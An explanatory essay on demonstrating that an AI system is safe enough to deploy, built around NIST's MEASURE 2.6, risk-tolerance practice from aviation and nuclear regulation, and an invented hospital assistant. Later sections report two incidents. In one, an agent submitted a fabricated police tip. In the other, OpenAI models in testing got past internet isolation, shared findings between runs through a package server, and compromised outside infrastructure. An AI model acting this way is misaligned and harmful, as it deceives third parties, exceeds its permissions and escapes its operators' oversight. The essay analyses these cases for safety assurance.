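# Showing that an AI system is safe enough to deploy: residual risk, risk tolerance and safe failure

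## What has to be shown, and the terms it is stated in

Before an organisation deploys an AI system, it has to decide whether the risk left after all its safeguards is small enough to accept. This applies to a hospital with a program that reads scans, a carmaker with a driving system, and an AI developer with a general-purpose model that people will use for purposes nobody listed. All of these systems make errors and testing finds only some of them, so some risk will remain. The organisation therefore has to declare how much risk it will bear, estimate how much remains, and show that the estimate is within the declared level. It also has to show what the system does in cases its builders did not prepare it for, because an estimate made on ordinary cases reveals little about unusual ones.

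The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this task in a single entry on safety, MEASURE 2.6, in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023. The entry is part of the framework's central catalogue of outcomes, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which is divided into four parts called functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, "map" the context and risks of a particular system, "measure" its testing and monitoring, and "manage" the response to the results.

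### The requirement in MEASURE 2.6

Under the entry, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks identified under the map function. Before deployment, it demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits. The safety metrics reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times when the system fails.

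That amounts to four demands, each of which calls for its own evidence:

- Safety before deployment: the organisation has to demonstrate it, so a lack of known accidents is not enough. A system that nobody has used yet has no accidents to its name.
- Residual risk within tolerance: this takes two quantities, an estimate of the risk that remains and a declared level to hold it against.
- Safe failure beyond knowledge limits, meaning the boundary past which a system was not designed to answer or act, or cannot do so with enough confidence.
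- Metrics for reliability, robustness, monitoring and response time: these carry the demonstration past the day of release, when the system is running and somebody has to notice that it has gone wrong.

A system can meet one demand and fail another. For example, a driving system might have a very low crash rate on the motorways where its maker tested it but be unable to stop safely when snow hides the lane markings. This defect would not show up in a crash rate averaged over ordinary trips.

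MEASURE 2.6 also depends on documentation produced under the MAP function. NIST asks organisations to document their risk tolerances under MAP 1.5, the system's knowledge limits under MAP 2.2, and the likelihood and magnitude of each impact under MAP 5.1. Without these records, an organisation would have nothing to compare its test results with. Under MEASURE 1.1, NIST also asks organisations to document any risks they will not or cannot measure.

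### Harm, hazard, risk and tolerance

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

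Hazard and risk are easily confused in practice. A wrong dose in a written reply to a patient is a hazard whether it occurs once a decade or ten times a day. Its risk depends on how often it occurs and how badly it hurts people. ISO/IEC split the probability of harm into three elements, any of which a safeguard can act on: how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

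NIST uses nearly the same definition. Its *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but the consequences may be good as well as bad. This is why MEASURE 2.6 contains the phrase "residual negative risk". From here on, risk always means risk of harm.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. In Guide 51, safeguards include design changes, protective devices, training, supervision and instructions for users. NIST's computer-security glossary defines *residual risk* similarly, as the portion of risk remaining after controls or countermeasures. Guide 51 has no entry for inherent risk, which here means the risk before any safeguards. The difference between inherent and residual risk is the risk reduction that the organisation attributes to its safeguards.

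Both figures are worth recording, because two systems can have the same residual risk for different reasons. One may seldom do anything dangerous, while the other relies on human checkers to catch most of the dangerous things it does. If the checkers are overworked for a month, only the second system becomes more dangerous. ISO/IEC rank safer design first, then guards and protective devices, and information for users last, because even well-designed guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. They also warn that a measure against one risk can create another that is intolerable.

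Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation or regulator has declared it will bear. The two sources differ on whose judgement this is. NIST defines tolerance as the readiness of the organisation, or of another party involved with the system, to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and adds that law and regulation can influence it. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". These two levels can differ. Patients bear the risk of a medical program, for example, but the program serves the objectives of a hospital or a vendor. Taken alone, MEASURE 2.6 would let an organisation pass by declaring a tolerance high enough to cover whatever it had built. NIST offers little protection against this. It says that organisations should follow existing rules for their sector and, where none exist, define a "reasonable"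 tolerance.

### Why "safe" does not mean free of risk

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/IEC note that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when every product includes hazards and therefore leaves some residual risk. They advise against using the adjective where it adds nothing, and suggest "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, applies the same definition to electrical energy storage in its entry *safety* (2023), with a note that the intolerable level of risk should be defined case by case.

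NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes a definition of safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 technical specification. By that definition, a system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This sounds stricter than Guide 51 because it mentions no tolerable level of risk, but it applies only under the defined conditions. It also doesn't specify how probable a harm has to be before a person counts as endangered, so a tolerable level of risk still has to be set.

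The two definitions together help to explain why MEASURE 2.6 lists both safety and risk tolerance. Under Guide 51 alone, the two demands would be the same, because a system whose risk is tolerable is safe by definition. Under TS 5723, the demand for safety draws attention to the conditions of use, and the tolerance sets the acceptable level of risk. A usable claim needs to state both the conditions and the level. "This driving system is safe" cannot be tested, but it could be if it were restated as "On dry motorways in daylight, this driving system causes fewer than a stated number of serious injuries per million kilometres".

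An organisation whose risk is below a threshold may still leave in place a danger that it could remove cheaply. ISO/IEC therefore ask for a review of the tolerable level, in particular when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement economically feasible. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, since some incidents will happen anyway and the attempt draws scarce resources away from the worst of them. It says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process.

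### What NIST leaves open

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary, not specific to any sector and "use-case agnostic". NIST writes that the framework's actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. Users may pick the entries that suit them. By contrast, Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act makes acceptable residual risk a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

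The larger gap is that NIST gives no numbers. It says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and the application. It also attaches no failure rate, number of test cases or level of statistical confidence to MEASURE 2.6. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the difficulties of specifying a tolerance are unresolved. It also cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. An organisation that cannot estimate its residual risk has therefore not met the requirement, whatever it suspects the level of risk to be.

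NIST says that when an AI system presents unacceptable negative risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples are significant negative impacts that are imminent, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks. How the system is stopped matters because abruptly switching off a system that people rely on can hurt them.

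NIST is now rewriting the framework. Notices on the web edition say that a revised version is in progress, but as of early December 2026 the overview page lists no draft. NIST says that one of its instructions, from the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. MEASURE 2.6 mentions none of these, so the instruction does not affect it, though the revision could go further. The newest related item that NIST lists is a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a critical infrastructure profile, a version of the guidance fitted to that field. NIST has also renamed its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). That page was last modified on 30 September 2026 and still lists the framework under its old name. Until a replacement comes out, version 1.0 is the text to work from, and it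 helps to record the version when citing MEASURE 2.6 in a safety file.

### What the Playbook suggests

NIST also publishes a Playbook, a voluntary companion with suggested actions for each entry. Its chapter on the measure function, NIST's *Measure*, lists seven actions for MEASURE 2.6.

NIST recommends that the organisation measure performance in development, in deployment and under stress, starting with test data and simulations before trying the system in production. The organisation should stress-test the system under likely problems, such as heavy load or a gradual change in its inputs, and then beyond its known limitations, with advice from experts in the field. It should also recreate the conditions of past incidents and near-misses. NIST also recommends chaos engineering, a practice from software operations in which engineers subject a system to extreme conditions to see how it responds.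 Finally, the organisation should document the range of conditions under which it has shown the system to fail safely.

Most of the other actions take place while the system is in use. Staff monitor performance in real time so that they can respond quickly, and they collect statistics on out-of-range performance, response times, down time and injuries. They write an incident response plan, practise it and time themselves. After tests and real events, they modify the system so that it fails safely in a wider range of conditions. They continually compare the accumulated results with the risk tolerance, and use the guidance on the manage function to handle the risks they find. NIST adds in its background notes that reports of safety failures often cite organisational dynamics and culture, and that independent auditors may bring an important outside view of the evidence.

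The seven actions are a sensible and fairly complete list of things to do, but a much weaker method for proving that a system is safe enough. Only one of them mentions the risk tolerance, and NIST does not explain how to turn test results into an estimate of risk that can be compared with it. For that, an organisation has to look to statistics and older branches of safety engineering, and NIST advises taking cues from transportation and healthcare.

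### An invented example: the hospital medicines assistant

The following case and its figures are invented. A hospital receives 200,000 messages a year from patients asking about their medicines. It wants an AI assistant to draft a reply to each message, and a pharmacist would check every draft before the hospital sends it. The harm is serious injury to a patient, and the hazard is a draft with dangerous content, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning against taking two drugs together.

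The hospital in this invented case will estimate its residual risk with one formula:

*expected serious injuries per year = messages per year × rate of dangerous drafts × share the pharmacist misses × chance that a missed one injures*

Because the hospital has fixed the severity at "serious injury", the risk can be stated as a number of injuries. Each factor after the first applies only to the cases left by the factors before it. The rate of dangerous drafts is a fraction of all drafts, the pharmacist's share is the fraction of dangerous drafts the pharmacist misses, and the last factor is the chance that a dangerous reply seriously injures the patient who receives it. The pharmacist's accuracy across all drafts does not belong in the formula, because a pharmacist who judges 99% of them correctly may still miss a large share of the dangerous ones if those are rare.

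The factors follow the elements of risk in Guide 51. The number of messages measures exposure, and a dangerous draft is the hazardous event. The last two factors describe the chances of avoiding the harm, first through the pharmacist and then through later events, such as a patient noticing that the dose looks wrong and telephoning. To estimate the inherent risk, the hospital would leave out the pharmacist and estimate how many injuries would follow if every draft went straight to the patient.

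The result is an expected number, meaning an average over many similar years, so a single year may bring more injuries or none. It also covers only one route to harm. The hospital would have to count other cases separately, such as a pharmacist introducing a mistake while correcting a good draft, or a patient coming to harm while waiting for a reply.

The organisation first describes the use and its limits, and sets the risk tolerance before it sees any results. It then tests the system and uses the results to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Next, it designs how the system detects cases it cannot handle reliably and how it fails in those cases. It sets out the argument and evidence in what engineers call a safety case, and someone with the authority to refuse decides whether to deploy. After release, the organisation keeps monitoring, because a change in the system, its users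 or the medicines they take can invalidate the demonstration.

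## Describing the conditions of use, the hazards and the knowledge limits

Showing that an AI system is safe enough starts with describing the system and its conditions of use, because a failure rate applies only to a particular system under particular conditions. A program that reads chest X-rays well at one hospital may do worse at another with older machines and sicker patients. NIST warns in its Playbook that AI systems depend on the context of their development and transfer poorly outside it, so organisations will have to rely on local evaluations. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, ask "What is the system?" as the first of four questions, drawing on their experience of critical systems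 such as aircraft flight control.

### Drawing the system boundary

Engineers draw a system boundary to separate the parts of the world that count as the system from the parts that count as its environment. Austin Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that designers who draw the boundary too small leave out things they are responsible for, so their safety argument never deals with the risks those things bring. If they draw it too big, they have to answer for risks they cannot control.

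For the invented hospital, the system boundary needs to include more than the language model. The model's draft depends on the instructions the hospital adds, the medicines reference it searches, and the part of the patient's record that the software passes to it. The text the patient reads also depends on the pharmacist who checks the draft and the screen used for checking, so all of these belong inside the boundary. Patients, family doctors and other clinics stay outside, and the hospital treats their behaviour as a condition that can vary. The model's supplier is harder to place because the hospital doesn't control its development work, but the hospital can write a fixed model version into the contract and record that version as part of the system.

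The system boundary should also include the model's tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers a product that connects a model to a web browser, a terminal for running code, and outside data sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI added safeguards for new risks, including terminal access and broader user reach, two risks that tests of the model alone could not have measured.

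The description should list what the system has permission to access separately from what it has been instructed to do. The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a charity whose AI agent can read donor records and send emails, and whose staff have told it not to disclose confidential details. That instruction is text that the model conditions on. It may make disclosure rare, but the agent still has the access needed to disclose everything. If the charity removed the agent's access to the confidential fields, the agent could not read them, provided the access control worked.

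The description also has to cover how people will use the system, including in ways nobody wants. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that decision-makers must consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. At the hospital, it is easy to foresee a parent asking about a child's tablets from the parent's own account, or a tired pharmacist approving drafts without reading them.

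### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving. If a driving system is meant for dry motorways in daylight, its maker has to define those conditions precisely, such as motorways on its own map, visible lane markings, speeds up to 100 kilometres per hour, no rain or snow, and a time between sunrise and sunset. The car also needs some way to check each limit while driving. Even then, a limit can fail to capture the condition that matters. For example, a tunnel can be dark at noon, even though the time is between sunrise and sunset.

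The hospital states four conditions for using its hypothetical assistant: the patient is an adult, the question concerns medicines on an approved list, the message is in English, and it does not describe an emergency. Software can check the patient's age against the record, but it will miss a parent writing about a child. It can also match medicine names against the list, except for misspellings and foreign brands. The last condition is the hardest to check, because patients do not always know that they are describing an emergency. For example, "I think I took my heart tablets twice and I feel a bit sleepy" may describe an emergency but contains no alarming word. A person or system therefore has to understand the message before deciding whether the assistant should have received it.

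This affects the hospital's risk formula, which starts from 200,000 messages a year. Some of those fall outside the domain and should go to staff without a draft, so using the full 200,000 slightly overstates the exposure, which is cautious. But if the system drafts replies to some out-of-domain messages anyway, those drafts may be dangerous much more often than drafts for ordinary messages, and a rate measured on ordinary messages won't include them.

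Long explains that designers restrict the claim in this way because they are not interested in contrived scenarios that the system was never meant for. This limit on the claim is reasonable, but the system may still meet conditions outside its domain, such as snow on a motorway, and it must still fail safely there. A narrower domain makes the risk easier to estimate, but it also makes the system less useful and leaves people with more cases to handle at the edge of the domain.

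### Knowledge limits

A system can also be unreliable inside its stated domain. The NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021; NISTIR 8312) includes knowledge limits as its fourth principle, which also covers cases the system was not approved to handle.

The report illustrates both kinds of limit, design and confidence, with a program that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the input is outside the program's domain, and the program should reply that it found no bird. If the user submits a blurred picture of a bird, the input is within the domain, but the program's confidence may fall below an internal threshold. It should then reply that it found a bird but cannot identify the species.

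These examples are easy because the trouble shows in the picture. For the hospital it helps to separate four situations that call for different remedies:

- **Unfamiliar inputs** differ from the material that developers used to build and test the system. A patient might send the name of a foreign medicine that appears nowhere in the hospital's reference. The hospital can extend the reference and test again, or exclude such questions.
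- **Familiar inputs whose right answer has changed** look entirely ordinary. If a regulator lowers the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, patients go on asking the same question, and a model that learned the old limit may repeat it without any sign of doubt. The remedy is a current reference.
- **Questions with no answer** cannot be settled from the information available. A patient who started two new tablets on the same day may ask which one caused a rash. A better model would not know either, though a further question or an examination might help.
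- **Tasks beyond the system's skill** do have an answer, and a pharmacist could find it. An example is adjusting a dose for someone with failing kidneys who takes nine other medicines. The hospital can take such tasks out of the domain until tests show that the assistant can do them.

The apple is an unfamiliar input, and the blurred bird is a picture with too little detail to answer the question. A confidence threshold helps least with outdated answers and missing skills, because a system can be confident and wrong in both cases. The hospital therefore can't rely on the assistant's confidence alone to identify its knowledge limits. Hospital staff have to write down the limits they know of, and the rest have to be sought in the later work on detecting unreliable cases.

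### Finding hazards with HAZOP

A list of hazards written from memory tends to contain accidents the writer has already heard of. The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a more systematic method developed in the chemical industry in the 1960s. A small team goes through a design one part at a time. The team states what the designers intend to happen in that part, then uses a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to imagine departures from that intention.

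The hospital's team would include a pharmacist, a software engineer, someone who currently answers patients' messages, and a leader who keeps the discussion moving. Suppose they examine the step where the software passes the patient's current medicines to the model. This step is meant to give the model a complete, up-to-date list for the right patient.

| Guideword | Departure from the intention | Possible result |
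|---|---|---|
| No | No list arrives | The model drafts a reply without checking for interactions |
| More | The list includes medicines the patient stopped last year | The draft warns of a false conflict, and the patient stops a needed tablet |
| Less | The list omits a medicine from another clinic | The draft lacks a warning |
| Part of | Names arrive without doses | The model assumes a usual dose |
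| Other than | The list belongs to another patient | The advice fits the wrong person |
| Late | The list predates this morning's change | The draft repeats the old dose |

The team then looks for the causes, consequences and existing safeguards of each credible departure. In the row for "less", for example, a patient with back pain asks whether they can take ibuprofen. Another clinic has prescribed them the blood thinner warfarin, but the hospital's record does not show it. The assistant drafts a reply saying yes, although taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The existing safeguard is the pharmacist, who sees the same incomplete record and so has no reason to object. The team might therefore require the assistant to ask what else the patient takes before drafting any advice on a new medicine.

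That finding also affects the risk formula, because the pharmacist will miss a much larger share of dangerous drafts when the error comes from the record than when it is visible in the text. A single average would hide this difference, and a test with only visible errors would overstate how well the pharmacist catches dangerous drafts.

HAZOP tends to miss harm that arises when every part does what its designers intended. Analysts examine one departure from the intention at a time, so they can easily overlook combinations. The method also works best when the intention is simple, such as "the list is complete and current". An intention such as "the draft is good advice" can fail in too many ways to list briefly, and the guide word "other than" would cover every bad reply that a language model could write.

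### Finding hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. An analyst asks who or what gives commands in the system, what information they act on, and when a command would be unsafe. The method can identify hazards that arise even when no component fails.

The analysis has four steps. First, the hospital names the loss it wants to prevent, serious injury to a patient, and the hazards that could lead to it, such as a wrong dose in a reply or a long wait for urgent advice. Second, it draws the control structure. The pharmacy manager sets staffing and targets, the pharmacist approves, edits or rejects drafts, and the software sends what the pharmacist approves. Reports on response times and complaints pass information back up.

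Third, the analysts take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. For "approve the draft", they go through four possibilities:

- The pharmacist does not approve a correct reply, and the patient goes without advice that is needed that day.
- The pharmacist approves a reply with a wrong dose.
- The approval comes at the wrong time, for example after the patient has sent a second message that corrects the first.
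- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies to continuous actions, so the analysts turn to the pharmacist's reading, which may end before the paragraph with the dose.

Fourth, they ask how each unsafe action could happen. A pharmacist might approve a wrong dose because the last 300 drafts were fine, the queue is long, and the patient's record is two clicks away. The manager might see replies going out faster and raise the target, because the reports leave out the errors that pharmacists miss. Both are responding sensibly to the information they have. The hospital could cap drafts per hour, show the record beside the draft, and measure missed errors.

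STPA finds this sort of organisational cause more readily than HAZOP does, but it can examine only the relationships in the diagram. If the analysts forget that patients forward replies to relatives, they will not ask what happens when a relative follows the advice. STPA also produces long lists of unsafe actions but doesn't estimate how probable each one is. Neither method can reveal that a particular model confuses two medicines with similar names. The analysts can list "wrong medicine" as a hazard, but they need tests to find out which medicines the model gets wrong and how often.

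### When nobody can list the uses

Both methods assume that someone can say what the system is for. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this in detail, because customers will use the same model to write contracts, run laboratory software and answer patients' questions. Ziosi and colleagues note that what such a model can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and the other systems around it, and they call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature. Sorting systems by sector or risk level doesn't give the developer a clear scope either, because a general-purpose model doesn't fit in one category and companies have a reason to argue for the one with the lightest rules.

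Boundaries are hard to define for similar reasons. One company may train a model, a second adjust it with further training, and a third build it into a product. Ziosi and colleagues find little practical guidance on where each company's responsibility ends, and no standard way to list what a system depends on. They say this creates blind spots where components join.

With agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, nobody can list all the actions either. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an incident at Anthropic in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in a Philadelphia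 police tip form with an invented sighting and submitted it. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. An analyst using STPA would have had to consider when "submit a form" is unsafe, but only if they had thought to list it as a control action.

### Long's argument

Long, a doctoral student researching safety assurance at the University of York, thinks the difficulty is more than missing guidance. In his November 2026 post, he argues that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there, because anyone who tries immediately faces unsolved scientific problems. He identifies these with agent foundations, a field that studies what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have goals, and how it can reason about a world that contains it. Classical theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from its environment,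 while work on embedded agency treats it as part of the environment it reasons about. The essay *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* applies this work to systems built on language models, and its author doubts that anyone can give strong assurances for a system not designed for formal verification.

*Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They turned an internal package server into a message board and used it to share discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent. They eventually compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Autio asks whether the agent was the model's weights, one running copy, the model with its memory and tools, or the whole group of copies communicating through the server.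 Each answer suggests a different repair. An engineer who had treated a single run as the agent would have missed the message board, because it linked separate runs.

The incident also undermines the usual idea of an operational design domain. A car's driving system cannot change the weather or the roads, but an agent that can run code and find passwords can change the conditions assumed in its safety argument, including its own access.

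This supports Long's argument about highly capable agents with broad access, but it is much weaker evidence that safety engineering fails for AI in general. The hospital's assistant writes text into a box, so the hospital can define a workable boundary for it without a theory of agency. The dispute depends on whether the system can move its own boundary, which depends on its abilities and on how well its operators enforce the limits.

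### Narrowing the claim to one deployment

An engineer can reply to Long that a safety claim can be limited to one deployment, with a fixed model version, named tools, known users and enforced permissions, so nobody has to prove a general-purpose model safe in general. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers divide the whole system into subsystems, such as an agent together with a program that monitors its outputs. They argue first that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. The hospital can also give the assistant no means of sending messages, so that its output appears only on the pharmacist's screen.

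This reply is good enough for the hospital to proceed, but it addresses fewer of the risks from more capable systems. Permissions are software, and OpenAI's models got past the controls around them. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, points out that the agents had considerable freedom in how they pursued their task and used it to expand their access. He holds OpenAI responsible for the conditions that made the breach possible. An agent can also do harm within its permissions, as the false police tip shows. Finally, the breach happened during internal testing, which a claim about deployment would not cover.

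Even if each organisation using a model shows that its own use is safe enough, this does not show that the model is safe enough across all of them. Suppose 500 organisations use the same model, and each shows that it expects no more than one serious injury in ten years. Together they would expect up to 50 a year. If the cause is a fault in the model, many of those injuries could happen in the same week, and each organisation would see at most one or two of them.

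## Setting the risk tolerance before testing

Each of the 500 organisations in the last example accepted one serious injury in ten years. Whoever chose that figure decided how much harm other people might suffer before the organisation would call its system unsafe. The organisation should choose this limit before testing, because a team that has spent two years on a system and then sees an estimate of 2.4 injuries a year can easily persuade itself that 2.5 is a sensible limit.

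The same temptation affects less visible choices. A team that hasn't defined its measure in advance can average over all patients when one group does badly, or leave out a bad month on the grounds that engineers were updating the software. Drug researchers register a trial's main outcome beforehand for this reason. The team also needs the limit to decide how many cases to test. A few hundred may be enough to show that a program misfiles fewer than one letter in fifty, but are far too few to show that it gives dangerous advice less than once in 100,000 replies.

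Ziosi and colleagues, like established risk management standards, call for criteria to be set before risks are assessed. Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act makes this order a legal duty by requiring providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

A limit set early may turn out to be wrong, particularly for a general-purpose model whose uses and abilities keep changing. NIST expects tolerances to change over time. An organisation can revise its limit openly if it records the old figure, the new one, the reason and who approved the change, and then tests on fresh cases. New evidence that a certain injury is worse than doctors had thought is a good reason to revise the limit, but the fact that the system would otherwise fail is not.

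### What a usable tolerance contains

A usable risk tolerance specifies the harm, its severity, the unit of exposure, the period, the population and the required confidence. Two regulators with decades of practice show why these details matter. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates industrial risk and formerly also licensed nuclear power stations.

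Severity needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance that accompanies a 2024 rule on aircraft systems, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would cause "multiple fatalities", usually with the loss of the aircraft. A note specifies that this means two or more deaths.

The same danger can look large or small depending on the unit of exposure. The FAA normally states probabilities per flight-hour, but when a failure matters only in one phase of flight, it tells manufacturers to assess the risk in that phase. If a fault can cause harm only on landing, averaging its risk over the whole flight would make it look ten times rarer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight, although each landing is equally dangerous. An AI developer who reports failures per word or per minute of use can make a danger look rarer in the same way.

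A limit on average risk also depends on whom the average includes. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a planned nuclear station at Hinkley Point, suggested that the average worker at a plant should face a yearly risk of death of no more than 1 in 5,000. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the regulator HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability, because the result would depend on whether the operator counted temporary, contract and non-radiation workers. An operator could have met the limit by including more workers who were never near the reactor.

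The period has to be long enough for the harm to appear. HSE explains that radiation workers' added risk of death is essentially zero for the first 10 to 20 years and peaks 10 to 20 years after exposure ends, so HSE averages the risk over the years of exposure. Harm from a medicine can also take months to appear, so a hospital that counts injuries for only a week after each reply will miss some.

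Finally, "no more than 2 injuries a year" could refer to the best estimate or, more strictly, to an upper bound. A best estimate of 1.9 from a small test might be compatible with a true figure of 6. If the tolerance requires 95% confidence, the organisation has to compare the limit with the upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the test results at that confidence.

### Absolute limits in aviation and nuclear power

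The simplest form of tolerance is a fixed ceiling that applies to every applicant. The FAA matches its ceilings to severity:

| Failure condition | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Allowed average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million or less |
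| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure, one catastrophe per billion flight-hours, applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each distinct way the aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, though people often quote it as an overall limit. The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that system failures caused a tenth of them, which gave one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

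A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take over 300 years to accumulate a billion hours, so any one failure condition at the limit would be very unlikely to occur in service. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have a catastrophe about every three years on average. The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough on its own where experience shows that the failure can occur. It also requires that no single failure, however improbable, causes a catastrophe.

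A developer who promises one failure in a billion from a language model is using the FAA's number without the method that supports it. The FAA intends its numbers only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as the wearing out of parts with known failure rates. Where systems are too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts evidence that engineers followed a disciplined process to find and correct design errors. The more severe a failure would be, the more rigorous that process must be.

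HSE started from risks that people already run. It found that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and made this the limit for workers. For members of the public, who have not chosen the work, it set a lower limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk from any large industrial plant. That was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE suggested that a risk of 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. This is about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't cause people to change their ordinary behaviour.

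Both figures measure the risk to one person, which is a poor guide to disasters. HSE therefore also considers societal risk, the risk to society from all the potential harm. It compares nuclear accidents with events such as a freak tide overtopping the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the yearly chance of this below 1 in 1,000. From such cases it infers that 1 in 1,000 is perhaps the highest yearly chance of a major disaster that society will tolerate, and that society might reasonably demand a lower one where it has a choice. HSE adds that the relevant risk is the total from the whole family of reactors, since any of them could have the accident. Likewise, the relevant risk for the 500 organisations that share one AI model is their combined risk.

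An absolute limit prevents a manufacturer from passing merely by being safer than a bad competitor. But checking a system against the limit requires a precise enough estimate of its risk, and HSE calls its own figures "unavoidably broad estimates". The limit also gives an organisation no reason to improve once its risk is below it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law deals with that last problem by requiring organisations to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE combines this duty with its two limits to divide risks into three bands. Above the upper limit, the regulator refuses the activity whatever its benefits. Below the lower limit, the operator need not pay for further improvements, provided it keeps up its precautions. Between the limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable,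 taking into account the benefits of the activity and the cost of reducing the risk further.

HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" for this reason. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is, while tolerating it means living with it for some benefit, keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. Most regulated risks lie in the middle band, so ALARP is mostly applied there.

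In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal held that a precaution is "reasonably practicable" unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer may therefore have to take a precaution that costs more than its benefit is worth. Suppose the invented hospital could spend £30,000 on a software change that displays the patient's record beside the draft, and that this would prevent an expected 0.5 serious injuries in its first year. That is £60,000 per injury avoided, and the hospital would struggle to justify refusing it. If having a second pharmacist read every draft would cost £900,000 a year and prevent a further 0.1 injuries a year, that would be £9 million per injury, and the hospital could reasonably decline.

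HSE later applied the framework beyond nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports in its foreword that a consultation drew over 150 responses and that nobody identified an area where the proposed criteria would create difficulties. Those respondents had no reason to consider present-day AI, whose harms may not be deaths and may not occur near an identifiable plant. ALARP also relies on a fair comparison of cost with risk, and the organisation making the comparison usually pays the cost. For example, it can work out the cost of a second pharmacist from its payroll, but it has to estimate the injuries the pharmacist would prevent, and it can argue for a low estimate.

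### Comparison with existing practice

Another approach is to ask whether the new system is at least as safe as what it replaces. French transport engineers call this GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues describe it as requiring that a new transport system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The rule is easy to explain, and a regulator does not have to put a price on a life or decide how many deaths are tolerable. AI developers use a looser version of this rule when they estimate marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline.

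The word "globally" allows one risk to rise if others fall by at least as much. A driving system could therefore pass by preventing 100 deaths among drivers who fall asleep while causing 50 among cyclists. Total deaths would fall, but the cyclists would have good reason to object. A regulator can prevent this trade by applying the comparison separately to each group.

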